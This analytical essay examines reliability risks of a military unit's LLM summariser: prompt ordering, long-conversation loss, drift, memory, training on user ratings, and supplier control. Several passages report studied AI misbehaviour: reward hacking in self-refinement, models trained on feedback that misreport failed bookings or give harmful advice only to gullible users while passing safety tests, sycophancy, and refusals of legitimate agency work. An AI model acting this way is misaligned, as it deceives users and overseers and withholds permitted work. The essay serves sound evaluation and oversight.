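Early models were very sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four labelled reviews in each of the 24 possible orders. Depending on the order, the same model could classify more than 85% of new reviews correctly or only about 50%, which is no better than chance. The low accuracy was mostly because the model gave nearly every review the same label. With one order, a GPT-2 model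 was 88.7% accurate, but a smaller version was only 51.6% accurate.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that changing only the formatting of prompts also changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, by up to 76 percentage points.

The order of examples usually matters much less in later models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested fifteen models, including GPT-5 Nano but none of the largest commercial ones. Reordering the same examples changed accuracy by about 2.0 points (one standard deviation), while choosing different examples changed it by 2.3. A tester could find a nearly ideal order by trying about a hundred orders on a few hundred labelled cases. However, the best order for one mathematics test was no better than a random order on another. The brigade can therefore choose an order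 once and keep it, as long as it checks again when the model or the task changes.

### Long conversations and long inputs

A problem from Laban and colleagues' experiments on split instructions shows how a conversation can mislead a model. The model must work out how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the melting is mentioned last. A model that answers before then will answer three hours, and it has to abandon that answer to reach the correct one of five hours.

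Laban and colleagues found that models' performance fell by 39% when a task's instructions were reworded and split across several messages. When they put all the reworded pieces into one message, the models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In the split conversations, the scores of good and bad attempts at the same task differed by about 50 points. With the temperature set to zero, the gap was still around 30 points.

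Laban's team later retested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the loss had shrunk to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. A model played the user in these tests, but models also do worse on real patients' follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, though follow-up questions may be harder. *ToolTurns* (November 2026) found a smaller drop for Claude Opus 4.8, from 74.7% on the first request to 68.6% on the second follow-up. The scoring may explain part of that drop, because the judge did not see evidence the model had gathered earlier in the conversation.

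Document search can also work less well when a question is spread over a conversation. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models with seven search methods on 750 questions that each required several facts. When the question was given in pieces, answer quality fell by 11.7% on average and the gap between good and bad runs grew by 47%. One cause was that the search missed more of the needed passages. A keyword search found 46% of them from the original question, but only 19% from the same information written as a list of clues. The models also had trouble combining the passages. Even when the search found every needed passage for both versions of a question, answers in the conversation scored 11.6 points lower.

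These losses vary so much that a buyer has to test its own combination of model and search program. Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7 points on average, although its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run. With some search methods, restating all the earlier clues eliminated the loss.

Models can perform worse on long inputs even without a conversation. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of documents. All of them did worse with the longer input, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. The brigade's input is 28,000 tokens a morning, so a session left open from Monday to Thursday would hold about 112,000.

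Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that accuracy fell as inputs grew, even when nothing distracted the model and it could retrieve everything it needed. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes the drop mainly to text that resembles the evidence. In five small models, the share of attention that went to the evidence explained 35 to 58% of the variation in performance, while length explained 2 to 8%. Both explanations give the brigade a reason to clear out old reports, since Monday's reports make Thursday's input longer and closely resemble Thursday's reports.

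### Drift, and output that comes back as input

An officer might paste the forty reports into one session, one at a time, and ask whether the commander needs to see each one. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested twelve models on similar yes-or-no judgements about computer code, forum comments and meals. A history of mostly "no" or mostly "yes" answers moved the next answer about five percentage points in the same direction. The effect was roughly twice as large in cases where the model had wavered to begin with. A borderline report about a family at a farmhouse would therefore be more likely to get a "no" after a run of routine reports.

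Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, so a limit of twenty messages per session would not help. The average effect is small and somewhat uncertain. Temkit's software could not interpret 7% of the answers, and the effect almost disappears under the least favourable assumption about them.

Debate and reading can also change a model's opinions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its political positions after reading long texts. These questions have no agreed answers, so a changed position is not necessarily an error. But an analyst who has spent an hour giving a model one informant's reports should assess the next informant in a new session.

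Drift does not necessarily grow without limit. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far three open models' token probabilities moved away from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a reference. They describe the average change from one turn to the next as

change = a + bD

where D is the current distance and b is negative. Drift stops when the change is zero, at D = −a/b. If a is 6 and b is −0.3, for example, a distance of 10 grows by 3 on the next turn, a distance of 30 shrinks by 3, and the conversation settles at 20. For Llama 3.1 8B they estimated a settling point of 20.4, which fell to 17.6 when they reminded the model of the user's goal. The conversations lasted only about ten turns, and a model can also settle at a level that is too poor for the task.

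A different problem arises when a model's output is fed back to it as input. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a model revise essays using scores and comments from the same model acting as judge. The scores rose from round to round, but human readers judged that the quality of the essays stayed level or fell. A brigade that has its model grade and rewrite the morning page until the grade is high could likewise raise the grade while making the page worse.

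Such a loop can form by accident. Suppose Tuesday's page contains a false claim that a vehicle was destroyed, and a clerk adds the page to the search index. On Wednesday the search program retrieves it and the model repeats the claim. By Friday an analyst can find three or four pages with the same claim, all stemming from one mistake.

Mistakes can also pass from one model to another. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models running a simulated hedge fund kept to their goal under pressure. But when they continued from the record of a weaker model that had strayed from the goal, they often strayed too and did not recover. There is a similar risk when a night shift hands its open session to the day shift.

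### Memory between sessions

Some products save notes or past conversations and add them to later contexts. This spares the officer from making the same correction every morning, but the product can also apply the correction where it doesn't belong. Suppose it saves her remark as "Vehicles that hit mines are disabled." A week later a mine destroys a truck, and the page describes it as disabled. The model's weights haven't changed, and a tester who starts with an empty memory won't see the error.

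Each brigade saves different notes, so a test of one brigade's copy is also a poorer guide to how another's will behave. How a model uses its stored history can also depend on how full the conversation is. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested personal assistants at three stages of a conversation, including one after the software had compressed the history. GPT-5 based its answer on the right evidence at all three stages for 76 of 100 questions. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, failed on 26 questions late in a long conversation but got them right after the compression.

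The brigade could turn off automatic memory and keep a short list of approved notes that everyone can see. Officers would lose the convenience of a tool that adjusts to each of them, and someone would have to review the list.

### Is ordinary language too vague for command?

Freestone's more basic objection is that people command these models in ordinary language. In a programming language, each symbol has one meaning and the programmer spells out everything the machine needs, whereas ordinary language leaves gaps. In an example from the psychologist Steven Pinker, Ralph is an elephant, elephants live in Africa, and elephants have tusks. Readers assume that elephants share one Africa but not one set of tusks, though the sentences don't say so.

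Armies reduce such gaps by using fixed formats for orders and requiring the receiver to read a message back. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Are Large Language Models Safe for Military Use?* warns that software which accepts any wording would undo this. Accepting any wording also creates a security problem, because instructions and documents reach the model as one stream of text. An enemy who gets a sentence into a document the model reads may be able to influence what it does. Freestone would let the Australian Army use language models for summaries, translation and office work, but not for battlefield decisions.

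Human orders have the same defect, as Freestone acknowledges. After a vague order led to the charge of the Light Brigade in the Crimean War, armies kept spoken orders but added checks. Some of those checks work with a model. For example, it can give a back brief, restating the task in its own words before it starts so that the officer can correct a misunderstanding. This takes the officer some time on every request.

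Freestone replies that matching human reliability would still not be enough, because a model doesn't share a soldier's training and nobody can court-martial it. That is a good reason to keep models from issuing orders, but a weaker objection to a morning page that a named officer approves. Freestone's paper contains no error rates, so it can't show how often ambiguity misleads a particular model. Ambiguity is clearly a problem, though, since rewording a request changed the models' advice in the crisis simulations by Shrivastava and colleagues.

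Giving the summariser commands in a formal language would not help the brigade much, because the forty reports would still be in English. A report form with a box for nearby civilians would help more, because it would make the family at the farmhouse harder to miss. But soldiers would spend longer on each report and might leave out details that fit no box.

### What the brigade can control, and what it gives up

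Engineers test an aircraft within limits of speed and altitude, and pilots stay inside them. The brigade can set similar limits on its summariser's context.

The brigade would start by giving the whole configuration one version number. Any change to it, even to the order of the examples, gets a new number and a regression test. The incident reports change daily, so the brigade fixes their format and order instead of their content. A model's name is not enough to identify it. Temkit could not tie the names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 to dated versions, so a later request under the same name may reach an updated model. The brigade's contract should specify an exact version and require notice before it changes. This stability means that the brigade has to wait for improvements, and an officer who wants a different layout has to request it instead of typing a new instruction to the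 model.

Each page would get its own session, with perhaps two corrections allowed. After that, a program would open a new session and send the instruction, the reports and the officer's corrections in one message. Repeating everything at the end of the old session works less well. When Laban and colleagues did that, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 93.0 when it had complete instructions from the start. The officer would have to check that the combined message matches what she meant, and she might lose parts of the earlier draft that she liked.

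Sorting reports by urgency calls for a new session for each report, as Temkit recommends. This takes forty requests instead of one conversation, and the model can't link reports 12 and 31, which describe the same incident. The brigade therefore still needs a session with all forty reports to write the page.

A named officer would approve every document in the search index, and the model's own pages would be kept out of it. At night, a warning about a new type of mine may wait hours for approval. Incident reports can't be protected this way, because the model has to read them as they arrive, and they may quote enemy messages. The brigade should therefore not let the model send messages or change files, so staff would have to distribute the model's pages themselves.

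Testers could take 100 past mornings and produce five pages for each: one from the original reports, one with the reports in reverse order, one with twice as many reports, one after a typed correction, and one with an outdated document among the search results. At twenty minutes a page, checking all 500 would take 167 hours, or about a month of one officer's time, and the pages based on twice as many reports would take longer. If reversing the reports causes more omissions, the testers should find out which positions are risky. If 100 pages of one kind contain no serious omissions, the testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of such pages would contain one.

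A program can then count the reports, tokens and corrections in each request and reject any request that goes beyond what the testers tried. It will reject requests most often on the worst nights, when the staff have the least time to write the page by hand. If an enemy offensive produces 150 reports, they will have to write it by hand unless the testers have also covered a way to split the work by battalion.

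These limits suit a summariser much better than a planning tool such as COA-GPT, whose plans improved when a commander commented on them. A planning cell could allow longer sessions and more comments, but its testers would have to test a far wider range of comments, including mistaken ones.

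## Should a fielded model learn from its users or be updated by its supplier?

The brigade's limits on context work only while the weights stay the same. But officers who correct the same mistake every morning will want the model to stop making it, and the supplier will eventually offer a better model. Either way the brigade gets new weights, so its old test results no longer apply to the model it is using.

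### From a thumbs-up to new weights

Suppose each morning page has a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button. A click stores the reports, the page and the verdict. To train on these records, the developer turns each verdict into a number called a reward, such as +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that answers with higher rewards become more likely, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes.

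Suppose two units report gunfire near a bridge, and the evidence doesn't settle who fired. The model can write a cautious page that leaves the question open or a confident one that blames the enemy. Officers give a thumbs-up to 60% of the cautious pages and 80% of the confident ones. The average rewards are then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for caution and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for confidence. Let p be the chance that the model writes the confident page, and d the gap between the scores it gives the two versions. In a simple form of training, with the step size set to 1, each round changes the gap as follows:

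change in d = 2p(1 − p)(0.6 − 0.2)

If p starts at 50%, the first round widens the gap by 0.2, which softmax converts into a probability of 55%.

| Rounds of training | Chance of the confident page |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 16 | 90% |

Who actually fired appears nowhere in the formula.

Developers therefore combine ratings with other signals, such as checks on accuracy. Suppose an accuracy check scores the cautious page 0.5 higher than the confident one, while users rate the confident page 0.4 higher. If both signals count equally, the cautious page scores 0.05 higher overall. If users' ratings count for 60% of the total, the confident page scores 0.04 higher, and training pushes the model towards writing confident pages.

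The main objections to learning from users apply at different stages of this process.

| Stage | Objection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Users may reward agreement over truth | Staff approve pages that support the colonel's plan |
| Rating | Careless or hostile users can skew the signal | A clerk clicks thumbs-up on every page to clear his screen |
| Training | Sensitive data may enter the weights | A rated page names an informant |
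| Training | A gain in one task can cost another | Officers like short pages, and the model starts to shorten translations too |
| Fielding | The new model is not the tested one | January's test results describe January's weights |

Sensitive data is hard to remove once a model has memorised it. The brigade can delete a document from a search index, but nobody can pick out the weights that hold an informant's name. The reliable fix is to go back to an earlier version of the model and retrain it without that record. Until then, staff in another unit might extract the name from a shared model even though they can't access the original report. The brigade should therefore train only on material that everyone who will use the model is allowed to see.

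None of these training problems arises when an officer types a correction into a single session, so Johansson and Riihonen's objection to user feedback is much stronger against a system that trains on that feedback.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In a planning cell, such a model might praise whichever plan the commander already preferred.

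The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's early diagnosis of its own model includes no comparison with a version trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

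OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, largely because people in a small user trial seemed to like it. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which gave an advantage to a model trained to please users. An armed force that trains on officers' ratings would need a different measure, such as a count of serious errors, to decide whether a new version is better.

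The release began on a Thursday, and by Sunday the company knew it had a problem. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days, long enough for a military to strike 1,700 targets at the pace of the strikes on Iran.

### Rewards from people who cannot see the mistake

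Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one test, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. After training, the model often claimed the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Much like that user, an officer who reads the morning page without opening the forty reports sees only the model's account.

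In another test, on conversations resembling therapy, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details and gave them harmful advice, while responding properly to the others. It scored about the same as before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Testers who try a military model only with sceptical officers may similarly miss how it responds to credulous ones.

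Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing in safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The second, using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, often helped. It stopped the false claims about bookings, but the trained model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to notice. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so an auditor reading that reasoning would have found a rationalisation.

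The evidence has clear limits. Other language models played the users, each conversation lasted only one or two turns, and the trained models were small (at most 27 billion parameters) and are now old. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which training on feedback also led models to mislead human raters. Williams and colleagues consider paid raters harder to exploit than users, because the model usually has no information about the particular rater who will judge it.

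Hostile users are a further danger. Williams and colleagues list deliberately misleading ratings (feedback poisoning) among the causes of a bad reward signal. They warn that users could deliberately or accidentally train a model to behave harmfully only towards people with a certain profile. They did not test a deliberate attack, and the 2% of users in their experiment were gullible rather than hostile. Still, the result shows that honest ratings from the majority may not protect a minority.

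Users can manipulate ratings most easily on rare subjects. If only ten of 10,000 ratings concern a particular village, a person who supplied six of them would outvote everyone else. A force can reduce this risk by accepting ratings only from verified accounts, limiting how much any person or unit contributes on a subject, and having a second officer check unusual patterns. Trusted insiders and people using stolen accounts would still get past some of these checks.

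### What a rating at breakfast can measure

An officer who rates the page at 06:00 can judge whether it is clear and short, but usually not whether it is right, because that may emerge weeks later or never. If the page warns of an ambush and the convoy takes another road, nobody learns whether the enemy was waiting. If a strike destroys a building, it may also destroy the evidence of who was inside. Even a known outcome may not show whether a plan was good, since a good plan can fail because of the weather and a bad one can succeed because the enemy made a worse mistake.

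Suppose ten of every 1,000 pages the model writes have a serious omission, and officers notice only one of the ten. If they give that page a thumbs-down and approve the other nine, the ratings reward serious omissions nine times as often as they penalise them. Another fifty pages might get a thumbs-down for length or layout. Training on these ratings would probably improve the layout and could make the omissions worse.

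A corrected page is far more useful than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If an officer puts the missing mention of the family at the farmhouse back into the page and cites report 27, a second person can check the correction against the report before anyone trains on it. Investigations after an operation can also supply examples. These arrive late and cover only the events that someone chose to investigate, but they come from people who have looked at the evidence.

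### Releases on a schedule

With continuous learning, each rating could alter the weights within hours, before anyone had checked the rating or its effect. With periodic release, the fielded model stays frozen while engineers train a copy. The brigade's schedule might look like this, with guessed durations:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Collect ratings and corrected pages | 7 |
| Vet them and remove sensitive or suspicious records | 3 |
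| Retrain a copy offline | 2 |
| Run regression tests | 14 |
| Review the results and approve or reject the copy | 5 |
| Field the new version and keep the old one ready | 1 |
| **Total** | **32** |

An enemy who changes tactics every week will do so about four times between the first report and the release. More staff could start a new cycle every Monday and deliver a release every week, but the newest feedback in each release would still be 25 days old.

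Waiting for a tested update leaves known errors in place, but an untested update can add more errors than it removes. Suppose two of the forty daily reports now involve a new type of mine, and the model misdescribes it a fifth of the time. That is 0.4 errors a day, or about 13 over the 32 days. If an untested update eliminates these errors but raises the error rate on the other 38 reports from 0.5% to 2%, it adds 0.57 errors a day, and the brigade is worse off than if it had waited.

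A short test would probably detect such a bad trade. Testers could run the update on eight past mornings, or 320 reports, and expect about six errors if the rate had risen to 2%, or one or two if it were still 0.5%. If they reject the update at four or more errors, they will catch the bad version about 88% of the time and wrongly reject a good one about 8% of the time, provided the errors are independent. At twenty minutes a page, the check takes less than three hours. Passing it could justify an urgent release for the morning page, with the full tests to follow, but not for targeting, because eight mornings are too small a sample to show much about rare errors.

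Most weekly changes don't require new weights. An officer can approve a one-page warning about the mine and add it to the search index the same day, and the frozen model can use it for the next morning's page. The brigade can leave persistent problems, such as the model's tendency to drop casualty figures, to the scheduled releases.

A program that recognises vehicles in drone images may need retraining when the enemy changes its camouflage. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 CSIS commentary, Gregory Allen asked whether each retraining of an autonomous weapon would require a new senior review. He feared that this would make an already difficult approval process impossible to complete. He proposed that officials instead approve the retraining process: how engineers produce new training data, how they test updates, and which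 new features would require another review. He compared this with how car regulators handle software updates.

Approving the process is sensible if the tests are good, since senior officials have no special ability to judge a set of weights. But it relies heavily on those tests, and experiments by Williams and colleagues show that a model can pass standard tests while behaving badly towards a few users. The approved process should therefore include test cases drawn from the training data, where such behaviour is most likely to show.

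### Who controls the next version

A force can run this process itself only if it has the right and the means to modify the model. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) argues that the Pentagon needs military AI systems that it can have modified and upgraded when necessary. The supplier of a closed commercial model does the training. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic has led American courts to consider how much power this gives the supplier.

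Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. His department then ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the supporting memorandum. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also described a risk of "drift", in which Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

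The evidence did not support the fear of sudden interference. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic supplies Claude to the department as a finished model that doesn't change by itself. Once the model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. To update Claude, Anthropic trains a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it for use. This account came from Anthropic, but the government offered nothing to rebut it. By late March, the government had narrowed its argument to the claim that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

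That argument prevailed in the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the judges ruled two to one for the department on 25 September. The majority read a 2018 procurement law as covering the risk that anyone might manipulate a product's design or operation in a way that denies its function, whatever the motive. It had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but it wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A buyer can freeze the model it has but will eventually need a new version, and Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

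A buyer can reasonably worry that a supplier's training can produce behaviour too rare for the buyer's tests to reveal. A supplier can also block legitimate work unintentionally. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem, and the California court found no sign of malice. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on.

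Judge Henderson dissented. She thought the law covers subversion and deceit, and that Congress did not mean it to reach a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on how customers use its product. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) also criticises the ruling for creating uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

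A month before the appeals ruling, the California court had set aside another designation, made under a law that defines supply-chain risk more narrowly. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and saw no reason to expect the company to sabotage its model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating and told Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close".

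The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the California decision under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) predicts in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably agree to rehear it, given its record in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

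The majority's point about updates applies to every supplier of closed models, whatever happens to this designation. OpenAI intended to improve a widely used model with an update that made it sycophantic. Excluding Anthropic therefore leaves the department just as exposed to updates from the replacement supplier, and it must test a different model from the beginning. The White House's rule that companies may not materially modify military systems without government approval is only as useful as the tests behind each approval.

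A force can limit a supplier's influence by securing the right to keep running the last approved version. It can also keep a second supplier's model ready, though it must then test both. With an open model, whose weights it can download and train itself, the force controls later updates but still has to trust whoever trained the original. If the supplier and the force fall out during a war, the old version can keep summarising the forty reports, with new warnings added to its index, while testers examine a replacement.
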